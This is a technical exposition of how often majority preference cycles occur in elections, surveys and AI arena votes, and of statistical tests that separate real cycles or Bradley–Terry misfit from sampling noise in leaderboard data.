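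The theorem is strongest when the number of labelers is fixed and the number of responses grows. Because the weights stay within fixed bounds, more and more responses then have nearly equal weights, and a small panel's majority preferences will form a cycle among some of them. A language model can generate any number of responses, but people compare only a few of them, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. With four responses, three labelers and equal weights, the chance of a cycle is at most 4/18, or 22%, because each of the four triples has a 1/18 chance of forming one.

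A cycle can also exist in the population itself, in which case a larger panel would only confirm it. Liu and colleagues estimate that, with three responses, this happens about 6% of the time if every way of dividing the population among the six rankings is equally likely. But there is no reason to think that all divisions are equally likely in real populations.

Another limit of the Luce model is that it treats a labeler's tastes as unrelated, so their waiting times for two concise answers are independent. Real readers who like one concise answer will probably like the next, and some patterns in preferences, such as single-peakedness, rule out cycles altogether. Liu and colleagues partly relax the assumption. They show that a Condorcet winner still becomes increasingly unlikely if fewer than half the labelers have arbitrary rankings, even coordinated ones. The result still depends on the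 other labelers ranking independently according to the Luce model.

The effect of a cycle also depends on whether it occurs among the top responses. In another example from the paper, three responses form a cycle with win rates of 51%, 51% and 54%, while a fourth beats them with win rates of 53%, 52% and 51%. No reward model can capture all six majorities, but a developer who only wants the best response can choose the fourth. The cycle matters only if the training method also has to rank the other three.

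The chance of a Condorcet winner also falls toward zero as responses are added, but much more slowly than the chance of avoiding every cycle. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, found the exact rate for an odd number of voters under impartial culture. With n items, the probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for three voters, and the rate approaches 1/n as the fixed number of voters grows. Liu and colleagues extend this result to the Luce model, up to logarithmic factors, and use it to argue for Nash learning, a training method that doesn't give each response a score.

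### Cycles in real elections and surveys

Ranked ballots show how each voter orders the candidates, so researchers can use them to work out every head-to-head majority. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) did this for nearly 2,000 elections.

| Elections | Number | Average number of candidates | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 14 (1.3%) |
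| Australian states and cities | 328 | 6 | 0 |

Under impartial culture, about 24% of elections with five candidates and 36% of those with seven would have no Condorcet winner, even with only 25 voters. The two American cycles also depended on very small margins. In a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis with roughly 10,000 voters, one candidate in the cycle beat another by only 15 votes. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, the narrowest margin was 46 votes. These margins come from counts of all the ballots, so the cycles did exist among the people who voted, but a few dozen different ballots could have removed either one.

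Small polls produce far more cycles. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 polls from a free internet voting service, and about 26% had no Condorcet winner. This figure includes ties, which are common when few people vote, and the polls with a winner averaged only 33 ballots. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, checked 10,354 of its polls for cycles. He found them in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300. This decline is what we would expect if most cycles came from having few voters, though large and small polls may differ in other ways.

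How often a Condorcet winner exists also depends on what is being ranked. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a broad collection of rankings, including the results of sports competitions. A Condorcet winner exists in 86% of the cases, only a weak one in 8%, and neither in about 6%. Among rankings of cities, the corresponding shares are 37%, 28% and 35%.

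Surveys make it possible to study elections in which voters don't rank the candidates. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used 253 election surveys from 59 countries, with about 1,700 respondents each. Respondents rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the ratings were converted into rankings. A cycle left only one survey, on Peru's 2011 presidential election, without a Condorcet winner. That cycle disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella reweighted the respondents to correct for underrepresented groups. Across all the surveys, only five of 8,099 triples were cyclic, and four surveys had a cycle below a Condorcet winner.

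Makhijani and Ugander counted cyclic triples in seven elections and in Jester, a dataset of people's ratings of 100 jokes. The next table compares their counts with the survey results.

| Data | Counted by | Possible triples | Cyclic triples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven elections | Makhijani and Ugander | 1,757 | 29 | 1.7% |
| Jester jokes | Makhijani and Ugander | 161,700 | 90 | 0.06% |
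| 253 election surveys | Barbaro and Kurella | 8,099 | 5 | 0.06% |

Under impartial culture with a large electorate, 8.8% of triples would be cyclic, or about 14,000 among the jokes alone. One small election accounts for 18 of the 29 cyclic triples in the first row. It had 13 candidates, with an average of about 270 comparisons per pair, and 6.3% of its triples were cyclic. The Irish constituencies of County Meath and Dublin West, with thousands of comparisons per pair, had no cyclic triples.

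The jokes are probably a better guide to AI responses than the elections, because there are many jokes and people judge them by taste. Cycles among the jokes were still very rare. In the fighting-game data that Makhijani and Ugander also analysed, 476 of 6,545 triples (7.3%) were cyclic. But that data records matches between game characters rather than people's preferences, and with an average of only 42 matches per pair, chance may explain many of the cycles.

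### Why real rates are lower

Impartial culture makes every item equally popular, but real candidates differ in popularity. For each of 1,429 parties and candidates in their surveys, Barbaro and Kurella tested whether respondents were equally likely to rank it in every position, and they rejected this for all but seven. When one item is clearly more popular than another, a majority of a large electorate will almost always prefer it, so accidental cycles largely disappear. Cycles also become rarer as the number of voters grows in simulations where voters and candidates are points in space and each voter prefers nearer candidates. With three candidates, cycles occurred in about 5% of elections with 100 voters, 0.5% with 1,000 and 0.06% with 10,000.

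Real rankings also follow patterns that make cycles less likely. Barbaro and Kurella point out that voters seldom rank the party in the ideological middle last. In their survey of the 2017 Dutch election, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 15 respondents, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 8. With 938 respondents, both majorities could easily have gone the other way, but a cycle would require both to reverse while D66 stayed ahead of GroenLinks. The only ranking that helps to reverse both is GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, and only about 5% of respondents held it. Most other rankings that help to reverse one majority strengthen the other or leave it unchanged, so a cycle was much less likely than the two narrow margins might suggest.

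Makhijani and Ugander give a similar explanation for competitive games. A player who is good at attacking is usually good at defending too, partly because players work on their weaknesses. If language models that are better at code also tend to be better at writing and translation, cycles caused by different kinds of prompt should be rare for the same reason.

Accidental cycles are more likely in arena data than in the Dutch survey. In the survey, the same people ranked all three parties, so a chance reversal of one majority tended to make the other reversal less likely. In an arena, different people usually vote on each pair, so chance can reverse each majority independently. A leaderboard also has many more items than a typical election, and many of them are almost equally good, so the sample can easily contain cycles even if the population of voters has none.

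## Telling a real cycle from sampling noise

A cycle in a table of win rates may disappear when more people vote. Statistical tests can separate lasting patterns from chance. Each test for paired comparisons starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the analyst rejects only if the data would be very unlikely were it true. A test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time. Depending on the test, the null hypothesis may be that an order exists, that no order exists, or that one score per model reproduces every win rate. Rejecting each one supports a different conclusion, and only rejecting the hypothesis that an order exists is evidence of a majority cycle.

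### Counting cyclic triples

Counting the cycles in a sample doesn't show how many are real, because sampling noise alone can produce them. Three exactly tied models will form a cycle in the sample a quarter of the time, however many votes each pair receives. More votes make false cycles rarer only if the models differ. For example, suppose the true win rates are 51% for A over B, 51% for B over C and 52% for A over C. A sample of 300 votes per pair will contain a false cycle about 20% of the time, and a sample of 3,000 votes per pair about 3% of the time.

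A leaderboard of 100 models has 161,700 triples. If sampling noise made 5% of them look cyclic, there would be more than 8,000 apparent cycles even if none were real.

In 1940, Kendall and Smith introduced a test that compares the number of cyclic triples with the number expected by chance. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, evaluated this test by simulating 30 items with 10 comparisons per pair and building two cyclic triples into the preferences. The test detected the cycles 7.8% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate of a 5% test. A statistic that used the size of the margin on every pair detected them 81.8% of the time. The simulated comparisons produced numerical margins rather than votes, so the exact figures don't carry over to an arena.

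The number of cyclic triples is a weak test for real cycles. Thirty items form 4,060 triples, and if the items were equally good, about 1,015 of these would be cyclic by chance, with a standard deviation of 28. A few extra cycles would be hard to distinguish from that variation. The count also treats a cycle of 51% majorities the same as a cycle of 65% majorities. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) point out in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that the count does not necessarily rise as preferences move further from a transitive pattern.

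### Testing for a cycle

To find positive evidence of a cycle, an analyst can take weak stochastic transitivity as the null hypothesis and try to reject it. According to Toyoda (2026) in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Iverson and Falmagne developed a test of this kind in 1985. A likelihood-ratio test compares the highest probability of the recorded votes under any set of true win rates with their highest probability under win rates that satisfy the null hypothesis. The statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second.

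With three models the calculation is short. If the majorities in the sample follow an order, they already obey the null hypothesis and the statistic is zero. If they form a cycle, the least costly way to break it is to move the weakest link to one half. For a pair with n votes and an observed win rate of x, that move costs

D(x) = 2n × [x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2 − 2x)]

When x is near one half, D(x) is close to the square of the number of standard errors between x and one half, where a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. The statistic for a cyclic sample is the smallest of the three values of D, and it must exceed 2.71 to be significant at the 5% level. This means each of the three majorities must lie at least 1.65 standard errors above one half.

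The cycle among Claude 2.1, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo in the early Arena data falls far short of the evidence needed to reject transitivity, because the test statistic for its weakest link is below 1. Real cycles of this kind are hard to confirm. If each model truly beat the next 53% of the time, an analyst would need about 2,700 votes on each pair for an 80% chance of rejecting transitivity.

With more models, the statistic measures how far the win rates are from the nearest complete ranking. Twelve models have about 479 million possible rankings, so the calculation soon becomes difficult.

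In *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, Regenwetter and colleagues favour a different null hypothesis, that some mix of consistent rankings produced the win rates. For up to five items, such a mix exists exactly when every triple satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the win rates of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to at most 2. The test statistic compares the observed win rates with the closest ones that satisfy these inequalities. Three win rates of 75%, each from 100 votes, sum to 2.25. Chance typically moves that sum by only 0.075, so those votes would be strong evidence against any single mix of rankings.

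The three win rates in an arena cycle of 52% each add up to 1.56, so this test could not detect the cycle with any number of votes. It is better suited to one person's repeated choices. For example, *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied it to people who could choose up to 15 times between each pair of five items. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* had used a numerical index of intransitivity. In a commentary on that paper, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected that no model of choice supported the index, and they reclassified the participants using both null hypotheses.

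A Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under another, can provide evidence for transitivity as well as against it. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) studied language models choosing between gambles and compared each form of transitivity with a model that allows any win rates. They treated a Bayes factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

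With only three items, the Bayes factor can favor transitivity only slightly, but it can count strongly against it. If every win rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, weak stochastic transitivity starts with a probability of 3/4, because six of the eight patterns of majorities are rankings. Even perfect evidence can only raise that probability to 1, so the Bayes factor cannot exceed 4/3. With the five items that Song and colleagues used in each set, only 120 of the 1,024 patterns are rankings, and the limit rises to about 8.5.

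### Testing for an order

Failing to reject transitivity is not evidence that an order exists, because a small sample would usually give the same result even if there were a cycle. Toyoda therefore reverses the test by taking as the null hypothesis that weak stochastic transitivity fails in at least one triple. Rejecting this hypothesis is evidence that some ranking, possibly with ties, agrees with every majority.

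The statistic measures how far the votes are from the nearest cycle. Each triple has three win rates around the loop: A over B, B over C, and C over A. Adding D(x) for every rate below one half gives the distance to a cycle in that direction, and adding D(x) for every rate above one half gives the distance to a cycle in the opposite direction. The triple's statistic is the smaller of the two sums, and a leaderboard's statistic is the smallest value among all its triples. Rejecting the hypothesis of a cycle requires a value above 2.95 at the 10% level, 4.23 at the 5% level and 7.29 at the 1% level.

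Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 55% of the vote. Around the loop the rates are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.45. A cycle from A to B to C needs only one change, raising C's win rate over A from 0.45 to 0.50. With 1,000 votes per pair this costs

2 × 1,000 × [0.45 ln 0.9 + 0.55 ln 1.1] ≈ 10.0

The opposite cycle needs two changes, for a total of 20.0. The statistic is the smaller number, 10.0, which exceeds 4.23 and confirms the order. With 300 votes per pair and the same win rates, the statistic is about 3.0, which is too low to confirm the order. Confirming it would take about 420 votes per pair.

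The result depends heavily on the win rate between the best and worst models. If the Bradley–Terry model held, A would beat C about 60% of the time rather than 55%. With 300 votes per pair, the misfit would then be 11.8 for the cycle from A to B to C and 6.0 for the opposite cycle. The test statistic would be the smaller value, 6.0, which is enough to confirm the order.

Toyoda proves that the same critical values work for any number of models. Under the null hypothesis, at least one triple violates transitivity, and the test can reject it only if every triple passes, including that one. Adding more triples therefore cannot raise the risk of falsely confirming transitivity. However, a single close triple can prevent the test from confirming an otherwise clear order.

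A cycle can be ruled out even when two of the models are exactly tied. If A and B tie and each beats C 60% of the time, 300 votes per pair give a statistic of about 12. Ruling out a cycle is harder when all three models are close. If they follow Bradley–Terry and are spaced seven Elo points apart, like the top two on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, confirming their order takes more than 5,000 votes per pair.

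Toyoda compares the test with an earlier one by Haddenhorst and colleagues, which requires every true win rate to differ from one half by at least a fixed amount. In simulations where two pairs were exactly tied, the earlier test confirmed a nonexistent order far more than 5% of the time, and its error rate rose as votes accumulated. The error rate of Toyoda's test stayed close to 5%. This difference matters for leaderboards because near-ties are common there.

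Tests for a cycle and for an order may confirm neither, as with the three early Arena models. Their weakest link is too close to one half to confirm a cycle. The sample itself is cyclic, so Toyoda's statistic is exactly zero and doesn't confirm an order.

### Testing the fit of a score model

Leaderboards assume much more than an order, and some tests address that stronger assumption directly. In *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, Makur and Singh (2024) take as the null hypothesis that some set of Bradley–Terry scores produced the votes. Writing a_i for the positive weight of item i (the exponential of its score), the model requires that, for every compared pair,

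(a_i + a_j) × (win rate of i over j) − a_i = 0

The test estimates the weights from the data and sums the squares of the left-hand side. The estimates come from a random walk between items, in which a step from one item to another is more likely the more often the second beats the first. The walk visits stronger items more often, and each item's estimated weight is its share of the visits.

Chance errors make the square of an observed win rate too large on average. Makur and Singh avoid this by replacing the square with the share of vote pairs in which both votes went to the item. If an item won Z of k votes, that share is Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)). A large total then indicates a real departure from the model. Makur and Singh propose using a permutation method to set the threshold for this total from the data.

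Combining all the pairs makes the test sensitive. When every pair of n items has k comparisons, the smallest typical error in the win rates that any test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk). Quadrupling the number of items therefore helps as much as quadrupling the votes on each pair. But the test covers only pairs that people have compared, because the data would be the same whatever the win rates on the missing pairs.

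A test can reject Bradley–Terry because the logistic curve is wrong, even when there is no cycle. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extends the approach to other curves. The analyst chooses a link function F, and the null hypothesis is that every win rate equals F applied to the difference between the two models' scores. The statistic measures the distance between the observed win rates and the best fit of this form. If the test rejects the logistic curve but not the cumulative normal curve, the leaderboard may only need a different formula.

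Votes can reject both curves even when there is no cycle. If A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time, the order is clear, but no link function fits because A does worse against C than against B. Comparing near-copies can also cause a poor fit. They differ in only a few details, so votes between them can be more decisive than their scores imply, as *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports for versions of the same model on Arena.

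### Splitting the votes into a score part and a cyclic part

The Hodge decomposition measures the departure from a single score instead of only detecting it. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, borrowed it from geometry. Applied to votes, it finds the scores s that make the following sum as small as possible, where the weight w_ij is the number of votes on the pair:

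sum over pairs of w_ij × (log-odds of i over j − (s_i − s_j))²

The differences between these scores are the score part of the log-odds, and the remainder is the cyclic component. The two parts are orthogonal, so their weighted sums of squares add up to that of the original log-odds. An analyst can therefore calculate what share of the total is cyclic.

For a triangle with equal votes on each pair, the whole decomposition takes one step. Add the log-odds around the loop, divide by three, and subtract the result from each link. Take the win rates of 0.80 for A over B, 0.80 for B over C and 0.60 for A over C:

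| Link | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| B over C | 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| C over A | −0.41 | −1.19 | 0.79 |
| Sum around the loop | 2.37 | 0 | 2.37 |

The score part puts B 0.60 below A and C 0.60 below B. The cyclic component accounts for 47% of the total sum of squares, yet the majorities still follow the order A, B, C. They would form a cycle only if the cyclic part on each link were larger than every score difference that opposes it, and here it is 0.79, smaller than the opposing difference of 1.19 between A and C. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) gives the general rule for three evenly spaced items. If the score gap between neighbours is α and the cyclic part on each link is β, strong stochastic transitivity fails when β exceeds α/2, but a majority cycle appears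 only when β exceeds 2α.

If the pairs have different numbers of votes, the cyclic part is no longer equal on every link. It is inversely proportional to each pair's number of votes, so it is largest for the pair with the fewest.

Sampling noise always produces some cyclic component, so the raw cyclic share means little without a baseline. Xing gets one by simulation. He or she fits Bradley–Terry to the votes, then uses the fitted win rates to simulate the same number of votes on each pair as in the real data. The simulation is repeated 2,000 times, and the cyclic share is computed each time. The null hypothesis is that some set of scores produced the votes, and the test rejects it if the real share is larger than at least 95% of the simulated ones. Xing also adds half a vote to each side of every pair to keep the log-odds finite when one model has won every vote.

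For a single triangle, a simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. The estimated log-odds for a pair with n votes and a win rate of p has a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)). The variance of the loop sum is the total of the three pairs' variances. A loop sum more than 1.96 standard errors from zero rejects Bradley–Terry at the 5% level. The next table applies this calculation and the tests for an order and a cycle to the same samples.

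| Win rates: A over B, B over C, A over C | Votes per pair | Loop sum, in standard errors | Toyoda's statistic | Conclusion at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 55%, 55% | 300 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Nothing confirmed |
| 55%, 55%, 55% | 1,000 | 1.8 | 10.0 | An order; Bradley–Terry may hold |
| 80%, 80%, 60% | 300 | 10.0 | 12.1 | An order; Bradley–Terry is false |
| 55%, 55%, 45% | 1,000 | 5.5 | 0 | A cycle; Bradley–Terry is false |

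The sample with the strongest evidence against Bradley–Terry has a confirmed majority order, so even a very small published p-value for the cyclic component cannot show whether the majorities are cyclic.

When some pairs have no votes, Jiang and colleagues split the cyclic component further into the curl, which comes from triangles, and the harmonic part, which comes from longer loops that the available triangles cannot account for. Suppose people have compared A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, but not A with C or B with D. These four comparisons contain no triangle, so any inconsistency among them is harmonic. When every pair has been compared, the harmonic part is always zero.

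Jiang and colleagues suggest that when the curl is large and the harmonic part is small, the inconsistencies are mostly local. The order of the 27th, 28th and 29th items may then be unreliable while the order of the 4th, 60th and 100th is sound. They call the size of the leftover part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking but do not give a formal test.

### Finding which models are responsible

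Singh and Davidov supply the formal test that Jiang and colleagues left out. The null hypothesis is that the cyclic component is zero. Their statistic for Bradley–Terry data is

sum over pairs of (number of votes) × (observed win rate − fitted win rate)²

Singh and Davidov developed the theory for numerical outcomes, such as the margin in a basketball game. They say that the version for votes works well in early experiments but isn't fully satisfactory, because it does not properly account for outcomes that can only be a win or a loss.

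Including every pair can weaken the test, because pairs with few comparisons add noise but little information. In one simulation with a single cyclic triple among 30 items, a few pairs had 10 or 20 comparisons and the rest had two or three on average. The test detected the cyclic component 11% of the time using all the pairs and 68% of the time using only pairs with at least 10 comparisons. The improvement was so large partly because Singh and Davidov had placed the cyclic triple among the well-compared pairs. If the triple had been among the pairs with few comparisons, dropping those pairs would have hidden it.

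The overall statistic can also miss a small number of cycles in a large table. Singh and Davidov prove that if the number of votes per pair stays small and the number of cyclic triples grows more slowly than the number of items, the test eventually cannot detect them. An analyst who already suspects a cycle within a particular group of models can have a better chance of detecting it by testing that group separately.

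After rejecting a single-score ranking model, we would like to know which triples are responsible. Listing every triple with a nonzero loop sum gives far too many. Suppose 100 AI models follow Bradley–Terry exactly, except for an extra cyclic pattern among three of them. Each pair in that trio also belongs to 97 other triples, so 291 other triples have nonzero loop sums even with unlimited votes.

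*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* gives a model selection method that searches for a small set of triples to explain the whole cyclic component. The method first tests whether each pair's cyclic part differs from zero and flags the pairs for which the test detects a difference. It then adds the triples in which all three pairs are flagged and checks whether the enlarged model fits. If it doesn't, the method adds triples with two flagged pairs, and then triples with one. With enough data, the selected triples account for the true cyclic component. However, sometimes more than one smallest set fits equally well, so the method may select one when another would do.

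Okahara and colleagues replace this sequence of tests with one Bayesian model. The log-odds for each pair are the sum of a score difference, a cyclic part, and the effects of any measured features of the pair. The model shrinks small cyclic parts towards zero and changes large ones little. It also gives the probability, given the votes, that the win rates satisfy weak, moderate or strong stochastic transitivity. Unlike Toyoda's test, it allows pairs to have different numbers of votes. But for a pair with no votes, the result depends on the model's assumptions and on votes for other pairs.

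### Complications in arena data

All these methods are harder to use on an arena, partly because many pairs of models get few votes. In one public Arena dataset, Xing found only 74 pairs with at least 100 decisive votes, out of 496 possible pairs among 32 models. A cycle among three models can't be detected unless all three pairs have been compared. If the compared pairs form a chain or a tree, with no closed loops, some set of scores fits the observed log-odds perfectly, regardless of how the missing pairs would turn out.

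Toyoda leaves uneven vote counts and missing pairs to future work. An analyst could equalise the counts by randomly discarding votes from the more common pairs. For the three early Arena models, that would leave 351 votes on each pair. But discarding votes loses information, and it doesn't help when a pair has no votes at all.

Arena also concentrates votes on closely matched models. This helps to determine which of two similar models is better, but much of the data then comes from contests where chance can easily reverse the majority. It may also violate Makur and Singh's assumption that the choice of pairs does not depend on the results. If a site schedules more votes for a pair because the early votes were close, the later sample depends on the earlier results. Xing's test likewise takes the platform's choice of pairs as given.

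Any test for cycles has to settle how to count ties. Xing drops them, while *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which analyses about 1.8 million Arena votes, counts both "tie" and "both are bad" as half a win for each model. The choice cannot change which model has the majority, so it cannot create or remove a majority cycle. But counting ties as half wins does shrink the majority. If 31% of votes are ties, a win rate of 60% among the decisive votes becomes 57%. A test that treats these half wins as ordinary votes also overstates the noise, because ties make the results vary less than wins and losses alone would. Both effects make a cyclic component harder to detect, and Xing's evidence did weaken when ties were counted this way.

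Every test described here treats votes as independent. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena Compar:IA, acknowledges that its confidence intervals rest on this assumption and cannot account for repeat voters. Repeat voting could greatly inflate a test statistic. In the example where three 55% majorities gave Toyoda's statistic a value of 10.0, suppose the 1,000 votes between A and C came from 200 people, each of whom voted five times for the same model. The formula would still give 10.0, when counting each person once would give 2.0. Outside researchers can correct for this only in datasets that give each voter an anonymous ID, and not all public Arena releases do.

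Changes over time can produce a real cycle in the pooled data that never existed on any single day. Suppose B is always slightly better than C, and a developer updates A without changing its name, taking it from worse than both to better than both. If A meets C only before the update and B only afterwards, the pooled votes show A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. More votes collected in the same way would only strengthen the evidence for this cycle. Singh and Davidov exclude such cases from their definition of cyclic structure, which assumes that preferences stay fixed. An analyst can guard against them by comparing votes from the same period, though this leaves a smaller sample.

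Searching a large leaderboard for cycles also risks false alarms. Requiring all three majorities in a triple to pass a 5% test is strict for one triple chosen in advance, but if 100 models were equally good and people had compared every pair, about 40 of the 161,700 triples would still pass by chance. Similarly, even if Bradley–Terry held exactly, more than 400 triples would have loop sums at least three standard errors from zero.

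The Bonferroni correction accounts for testing many triangles by dividing the 5% level by the number of tests. With 161,700 triangles, a loop sum must be about 5.1 standard errors from zero to count as significant. A less strict alternative limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Analysts can also use half the votes to search for a promising triangle and the other half to test it. If they test only that triangle, they need no correction, but the test uses only half the votes.

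## What arena votes show

Arena votes depart slightly from the Bradley–Terry model, probably by more than chance would explain. It is unknown whether they also contain lasting majority cycles. No one appears to have published a count of majority cycles in the public releases of about 55,000 and 140,000 votes, or in any later release, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### How badly a single score fits

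Xing tested Bradley–Terry on a public release of 57,477 battles between 64 models on Chatbot Arena. Xing dropped the ties, kept pairs with at least 100 decisive votes, and then took the largest group of models that those pairs connect. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Connecting 32 models takes 31 pairs, and each further pair closes a loop, so the data contain 43 independent checks on whether the log-odds are additive, as Bradley–Terry requires.

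The cyclic component accounted for 4.2% of the weighted sum of squares of the log-odds. In Xing's simulations, noise alone produced an average share of 2.5%, and 95% of the simulations gave less than 3.5%. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, a share at least as large as 4.2% would occur less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test gave almost the same p-value (0.007), with a statistic of 70.6 compared with an average of about 43 expected by chance.

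The result depends somewhat on how the votes are prepared. With a minimum of 50 votes per pair, the p-value was 0.046, and with a minimum of 200, it was 0.008. Counting each tie as half a win for both models raised the p-value to 0.06 on the same 74 pairs, and the evidence weakened further when Xing also included pairs with few decisive votes. Xing attributes this to ties being mostly uninformative and diluting the signal.

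The votes depart only slightly from the Bradley–Terry model. Replacing the observed win rates with those from the best single scores loses 0.0034 bits per vote, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Subtracting the average contribution of noise leaves about 0.0013 bits, which corresponds to an error of about two percentage points in the fitted win rate on a typical pair. Each pair had about 200 votes, and with that many votes chance moves a win rate by about 3.5 points. The departure is therefore smaller than the noise on a typical pair, and it becomes visible only when all 74 pairs are combined.

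The largest loop sum for any triangle was about 3.0 standard errors from zero, which Xing considers unremarkable given how many triangles were checked. The highest-ranking triangles involved Claude 2.1 and two versions of GPT-4, but Xing attaches no significance to that.

None of this shows a majority cycle. A majority can contradict the fitted scores only if the cyclic part of its log-odds is larger than the score difference between the two models. Xing proves that when win rates are near one half, the information lost is about one eighth of the average squared cyclic part. A loss of 0.0013 bits therefore implies a typical cyclic part of just under 0.09, or about 15 Elo points. A cyclic part of that size could reverse the majority between two models with nearly equal scores, but not between models 50 points apart.

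Current leaderboards have many near-equal models. In November 2026, the top 22 models on Arena's text leaderboard were within 39 points of one another. If departures from Bradley–Terry are still as large as in Xing's older data, they could easily produce cycles among these models, though they could also leave the order intact.

### Why Bradley–Terry might fail

The test assumes the logistic curve, and a single score might fit with another link function. Xing therefore goes too far in describing the result as a rejection of every scalar score.

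Switching from the logistic curve to the cumulative normal curve in Thurstone's model, the most familiar alternative, would not remove a misfit of two percentage points. The largest log-odds in Xing's data are about 1.8, a win rate of 86%, and up to that point the normal curve can be scaled to stay within half a percentage point of the logistic curve. A less familiar curve might remove the misfit. With the right curve, a single score perfectly fits the earlier example with win rates of 0.55, 0.52 and 0.90, even though that example badly violates Bradley–Terry. Xing did not test other curves.

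Pooling different prompts could also explain the misfit, even if Bradley–Terry holds exactly for each kind of prompt. Suppose half the votes come from hard coding prompts, on which A leads B by 2 in log-odds and B leads C by 2, and half come from simple questions that all three models answer equally well. In the pooled votes, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% of the time, and A beats C 74% of the time. Given the two 69% rates, Bradley–Terry would require A to beat C 83% of the time. There is still no cycle, and neither kind of prompt favours a different order. Pooling voters has the same effect if half of them read carefully and half guess.

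Xing claims only that the result is consistent with uneven attention. Bradley–Terry might really be false because its curve is wrong, prompts are pooled, or attention is uneven.

Repeat voting is more damaging because it makes win rates vary more than Xing's simulations allow, which could undermine the rejection itself. For 43 independent loops, the likelihood-ratio statistic must reach about 59 to be significant at the 5% level. The observed value of 70.6 is only 19% higher, so the result would lose significance if repeat voting raised the variance of the win rates by about a fifth. That much repetition seems unlikely because Chatbot Arena had received fewer than three votes per person on average by January 2024, spread over many pairs of models, although a few people could have voted far more often.

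### Comparing two arenas

Wang, He and colleagues (2025) claim in *Inclusion Arena* that votes on their platform are more transitive than those on Chatbot Arena. The platform collects votes inside ordinary apps by occasionally showing users responses from several models during a conversation. They analyse 501,003 comparisons among 49 models, from about 46,600 users of two apps, one of which supplied 98% of the comparisons.

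Wang and colleagues used the disc decomposition, a method from Bertrand and colleagues that gives each model two numbers, u and v, instead of one score. The log-odds that model i beats model j are

u_i × v_j − v_i × u_j

If every v equals 1, this is u_i − u_j, which is Bradley–Terry. If the v's differ but are all positive, the formula can be rewritten as

v_i × v_j × (u_i/v_i − u_j/v_j)

The model with the larger ratio u/v wins the majority, so the ratio ranks the models. Bertrand and colleagues call v a model's consistency. A model with a large v more reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones.

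Cycles become possible when the v's have different signs. If each model is a point with coordinates u and v, it beats every model less than half a turn ahead of it in one fixed direction around the origin. If all the points lie on one side of the origin, this direction puts them in order from first to last, and the majorities are transitive. If they surround the origin, a chain of models in which each beats the next can lead back to its start. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, apart from borderline cases, a cycle exists exactly when the origin lies inside the shape formed by joining the outermost points.

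Wang and colleagues fitted u and v to votes from Chatbot Arena and their own platform, Inclusion Arena, keeping only pairs with more than 2,000 comparisons. The v values for Inclusion Arena were close to 1 and varied little, while the points for Chatbot Arena were more spread out. They concluded that Chatbot Arena has potential cyclic relationships and that Bradley–Terry is likely to be more reliable on Inclusion Arena.

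A wider spread does not support the claim about cycles. Take the ordered example with win rates of 0.80 for A over B, 0.80 for B over C and 0.60 for A over C. The disc decomposition fits it exactly with these values:

| | u | v | u/v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.00 | 6.84 | 0.00 |
| C | −0.20 | 1.00 | −0.20 |

The v's differ by a factor of almost seven, but all are positive and the order is A, B, C. The spread of v also has no fixed scale, since doubling every v and halving every u doubles the spread without changing any win rate. Whether the points surround the origin does not depend on the scale, and Wang and colleagues do not base their conclusion on it.

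Wang and colleagues also ran no test for noise. Bertrand and colleagues found that chess games between strong players looked fully transitive once they kept only pairs of players with more than 80 games. The result was less clear with fewer games per pair, so noise can make an ordered game look partly cyclic. The threshold of 2,000 comparisons makes the noise on each pair small, but it also removes most pairs. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues use a Chatbot Arena release with 1,093,875 decisive votes among 129 models. If the plot uses the same votes, at most 7% of the 8,256 possible pairs can have passed the threshold. With so few pairs, the data may not determine the v's well. In the extreme case where the remaining pairs form no loops, any set of positive v's fits perfectly.

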